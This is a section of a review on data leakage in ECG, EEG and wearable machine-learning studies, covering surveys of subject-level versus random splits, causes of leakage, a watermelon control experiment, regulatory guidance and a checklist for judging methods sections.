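Xiao and colleagues report that the share of ECG studies testing on new patients rose in the years before 2023. In *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (2026), Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues reviewed 46 journal papers, most from 2025, that used the 88-person dementia dataset discussed in the EEG section. They placed 12 papers in the top tier for sound testing, 12 in the middle and 22 at the bottom.

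The review's bottom tier covers other faults besides mixing patients, such as choosing features before splitting the data. The review's table lists a subject-level split for eight of the 22 papers in that tier. It also lists a segment-level split for one middle-tier paper, which belongs in the bottom tier under the review's rules. Going by the table, roughly 30 of the 46 papers kept test subjects out of training.

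That is about two-thirds, compared with the 27% that Brookshire and colleagues found in an older and broader set of EEG papers. Practice has probably improved in this field, but the dataset may be a favourable case because later users had an example to follow. Its creators, who also wrote the review, had published a classifier that they tested by leaving out one person at a time.

Other recent surveys give a mixed picture:

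- In Song (2026), in *New publication in BioData Mining*, a summary of a survey of 48 papers on detecting seizures in newborns, 16.7% of the papers had a high risk of leakage. Low risk was common.
- Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed studies from 2017 to 2024 that detect stress in daily life. Of 28 that built one model for everyone, 13 did not explicitly address leakage. Some of the 13 may still have split their data correctly.
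- In *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, only eight studies (22%) reported keeping all samples from a patient in the same set.

To measure a trend properly, someone would have to repeat one survey with the same search and the same rules some years later.

### Few patients and many segments

These surveys are based on published papers, so they show what researchers did but not why. The usual explanations need evidence of their own.

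The shortage of patients is a well-documented reason for cutting recordings into segments, but it doesn't explain why researchers then assign the segments to training and test sets at random. In the Alzheimer's experiment, holding out ten of the 98 people removes about as much signal from training as holding out a random tenth of the segments.

In a small study, the subject-independent result depends heavily on who is in the test set, which makes it less attractive than the high and stable figure from a random split. Researchers who don't know about identity confounding could easily take the stable figure for the better estimate. Saeb and colleagues warn that some investigators now using machine learning might lack the proper training. Lack of training is a plausible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, since 11 of the ECG studies and six of the schizophrenia papers reported both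 tests.

Software may contribute too. General-purpose tools for splitting data take a table with one record per row, and they can't keep a person's rows together unless the researcher also specifies which person each row came from. A random split is therefore the easiest option, but we can only guess how many researchers used one for this reason.

### Missing or confusing identifiers

Users of a public dataset can't split it by person if it doesn't say which records belong to the same person, but this can't explain the most common cases. About 61% of the studies in the review by Xiao and colleagues used the MIT-BIH database, in which the recording number identifies the patient, except for one man with two recordings. The dementia dataset also identifies its 88 participants, but some users still split its segments at random.

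Even careful researchers can group recordings incorrectly if subject identifiers are ambiguous. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* describes a dataset in which the same subject numbers recur in the folders for different diagnoses. A program that groups by number alone would treat a patient and a healthy person as one individual. The paper counts this as a form of leakage, although merging two people wouldn't by itself put either of them in both the training and test sets. The researchers solved the problem by combining the number with the diagnosis.

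Duplic
ates are a more serious problem. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* reports that public archives often include the same signal in more than one part of a collection. Several networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left the duplicates in. File names don't reliably reveal duplicates, so the researchers computed a digital fingerprint of each signal and removed exact matches before splitting the data by patient.

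### Competing with earlier scores

Researchers who test on new people are at a disadvantage because they have to compare their results with papers that didn't. When Racz and Csukly used REVE, the EEG foundation model described earlier, to detect schizophrenia in a public dataset of 28 people, accuracy was 98.3% with a random split and 73.1% on new people. The second figure is more useful to a doctor, but it looks worse than a published 97%. Review articles can add to the pressure to report high accuracy. More than 45 papers report accuracies of at least 95% for schizophrenia, and according to Racz and Csukly, none of the recent reviews that collected such results considered leakage.

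*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that authors care about these comparisons. It examined 101 papers that use the EEG dataset DEAP to recognise emotions. Of 21 comparable papers with a table of earlier results, only four listed an accuracy higher than their own, and thirteen left out at least three better models that had already been published.

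Authors thus tend to choose comparisons that favour their own model. This doesn't prove that any of them chose a random split for its higher score. A researcher could copy an earlier paper's split simply to make the comparison fair, but whatever the motive, an inflated result in one paper makes inflated results in later papers more likely.

Researchers also lose few citations by using the weaker test. In the survey by Saeb and colleagues, papers with record-wise splits had a median of 9.0 citations, compared with 10.5 for papers with subject-wise splits.

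### Standards that leave the split open

The AAMI standard specifies which databases to use for testing heartbeat classifiers, but not how to split the data into training and test sets. In the review by Silva and colleagues, 68 papers followed the standard and only 37 tested on patients not seen in training, so at least 31 followed the standard without testing on new patients.

The gap in the AAMI standard is one of the better-documented explanations, because anyone can check it, but it explains only part of the practice. ECG researchers have had the de Chazal split since 2004, and random splits are also common in EEG research, which the standard doesn't cover.

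### What reviewers could have seen

Khan and colleagues argue that peer reviewers share the blame. The DEAP dataset contains EEG from 32 people who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their feelings. Researchers usually cut each one-minute recording into shorter segments. In 58 of the 101 papers, segments of the same recording appeared to be in both the training and test data, and another four papers were too vague to tell. This leak is between parts of one trial, as with segments of the same seizure, so 58 is not the number of papers that had the same people in both sets.

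To measure the effect, Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier separately for each person to tell pleasant from unpleasant videos. The classifier compares a new segment with the five most similar ones in its training data. With uncut trials, its accuracy was about 53%. When they cut each trial into six segments and split the segments randomly between training and test data, accuracy rose to over 90%, and with 60 segments per trial it was nearly 100%. When they kept all segments of a trial in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52% however finely they cut the recordings.

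They then recorded a watermelon with an EEG cap for over an hour, extracted 40 one-minute "trials", and gave each a random label. Accuracy rose in the same way under the random split. A watermelon has no emotions, so the classifier could only have used slow changes in the electrical noise to match segments from the same minute. Using the test data to choose the classifier's settings also raised accuracy on the watermelon, from 50.5% to 77.6%.

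Altogether, 88 of the 101 papers had at least one of four faults, which also included using the test data to select features or settings. Only eight papers gave a working link to code or models, so Khan and colleagues found these faults almost entirely by reading the published text, and they conclude that reviewers could have found them too.

That conclusion is partly fair. These were mostly highly cited journal papers, and the order of steps in the methods section was often enough to reveal the leak. But Khan and colleagues did not see the reviewers' reports. Some reviewers may have objected and been overruled, and papers that journals rejected for this reason are not in the sample. It can also be hard to tell from the text how a paper split its data. At least two people assessed each DEAP paper and settled disagreements in a group, whereas a reviewer usually works alone.

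Thirteen of the 95 schizophrenia papers were published without making clear whether the same people were in the training and test sets. One sentence would have settled this, so these papers are stronger evidence that reviewers don't ask about it.

### When the authors meant a known patient

Some authors may have tested on patients seen in training because they intended the model for those patients. Miltiadous and colleagues accept a segment-level split when the aim is to study how stable a person's signal is within a session. Brookshire and colleagues counted studies that train a separate seizure detector for each patient as segment-based, even though such detectors can be legitimate. The review by Silva and colleagues lists a heartbeat classifier by Saadatnejad and colleagues as not tested on new patients, but that classifier is designed to train on five minutes of each patient's own ECG.

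The surveys therefore somewhat overstate how many papers are at fault, though probably not by much in wearables research, at least before 2017. Saeb and colleagues excluded personal models from their survey, but removed only one paper for this reason when they screened titles and abstracts.

This defence doesn't work for a lasting diagnosis such as Alzheimer's disease, because labelling the patient's recordings would already require the diagnosis. Calling the study exploratory and claiming only that the signal contains some trace of the disease doesn't help either, because with a random split the network may be recognising individual people rather than signs of the disease.

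*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* recommends splitting data by recording block or session instead of shuffling trials, even for models meant for known patients.

A paper's wording usually shows whether the model is meant for known or new patients, and how it was tested. "Personalised", "calibrated" and "adapts to the wearer" suggest a known patient, while "screening", "early diagnosis" and "decision support for clinicians" suggest a new one. If the model is presented as a diagnostic tool in the abstract, but the methods section describes splitting shuffled segments into training and test sets, the test doesn't support the claim. The table lists some common descriptions of the split.

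| Description in the paper | What it means |
|---|---|
| "We pooled all segments and divided them at random" | the same people are almost certainly in both sets |
| "Leave-one-subject-out" or "grouped cross-validation by subject" | the test people are new |
| "Ten-fold cross-validation" or "an 80/20 split" | unclear until the paper says whether it divided people or segments |
| More folds than people | at least one person is in both sets |
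| "An independent test set" | unclear, because the segments may be separate but the people the same |
| "A separate model for each patient" | known patients, so the order in time matters |

When a paper doesn't explain how the data were split, the number of test segments can offer a clue. Suppose a study has 14,700 segments from people with recordings of different lengths, and its test results add up to exactly 1,470. Holding out whole people would rarely give exactly a tenth of the segments, so the researchers probably split the segments at random.

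### What guidance asks for

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten non-binding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under one of them, training and test data should be "appropriately independent of one another", with patients, data acquisition and site listed as possible sources of dependence. The testing of the devices described earlier is consistent with this principle. Apple and Anumana both tested their finished software on people outside the development data before the FDA cleared it, though not necessarily because of the principle.

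Guidance for research papers mostly concerns what authors should report. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, authors should describe how they used their data, including whether they partitioned it. They could report an 80/20 split without saying whether it was by person. Most of the papers in the surveys above appeared before this guideline, so the surveys can't show whether it has changed practice.

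Researchers in individual fields have proposed more specific remedies. Racz and Csukly offer a checklist for studies that detect disease from brain signals. Sharma and colleagues propose a standard summary of each stress model. Song wants journals to require an explicit check for leakage, and funders to favour proposals with sound methods. Requiring authors to state how many people are in the training set, how many are in the test set, and how many are in both would add almost no work and would remove most of the unclear cases.

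### Questions to ask of a methods section

1. Will the model have labelled data from the patient when it is used? If not, every test person must be new.
2. How many people are in the training set and how many are in the test set? Percentages and numbers of segments don't answer this.
3. Did the researchers divide the people before cutting up the recordings? If they cut first, did they keep each person's segments together?
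4. Could one person appear under two numbers, or one recording in two files?
5. Which data decided when to stop training, which features to use and which model to report? If it was the test data, the score is too high even when all the test people are new.
6. If the model is meant for known patients, do the test recordings come later than the training recordings? Does the model do better than repeating the patient's last known value or usual level?
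7. Does the accuracy refer to people or to segments, and does its margin of error reflect the number of people?
8. Do the patients and the comparison group differ in age, hospital, equipment or medication?
9. Do the test people resemble those on whom doctors would use the model, including people with similar symptoms but a different illness?
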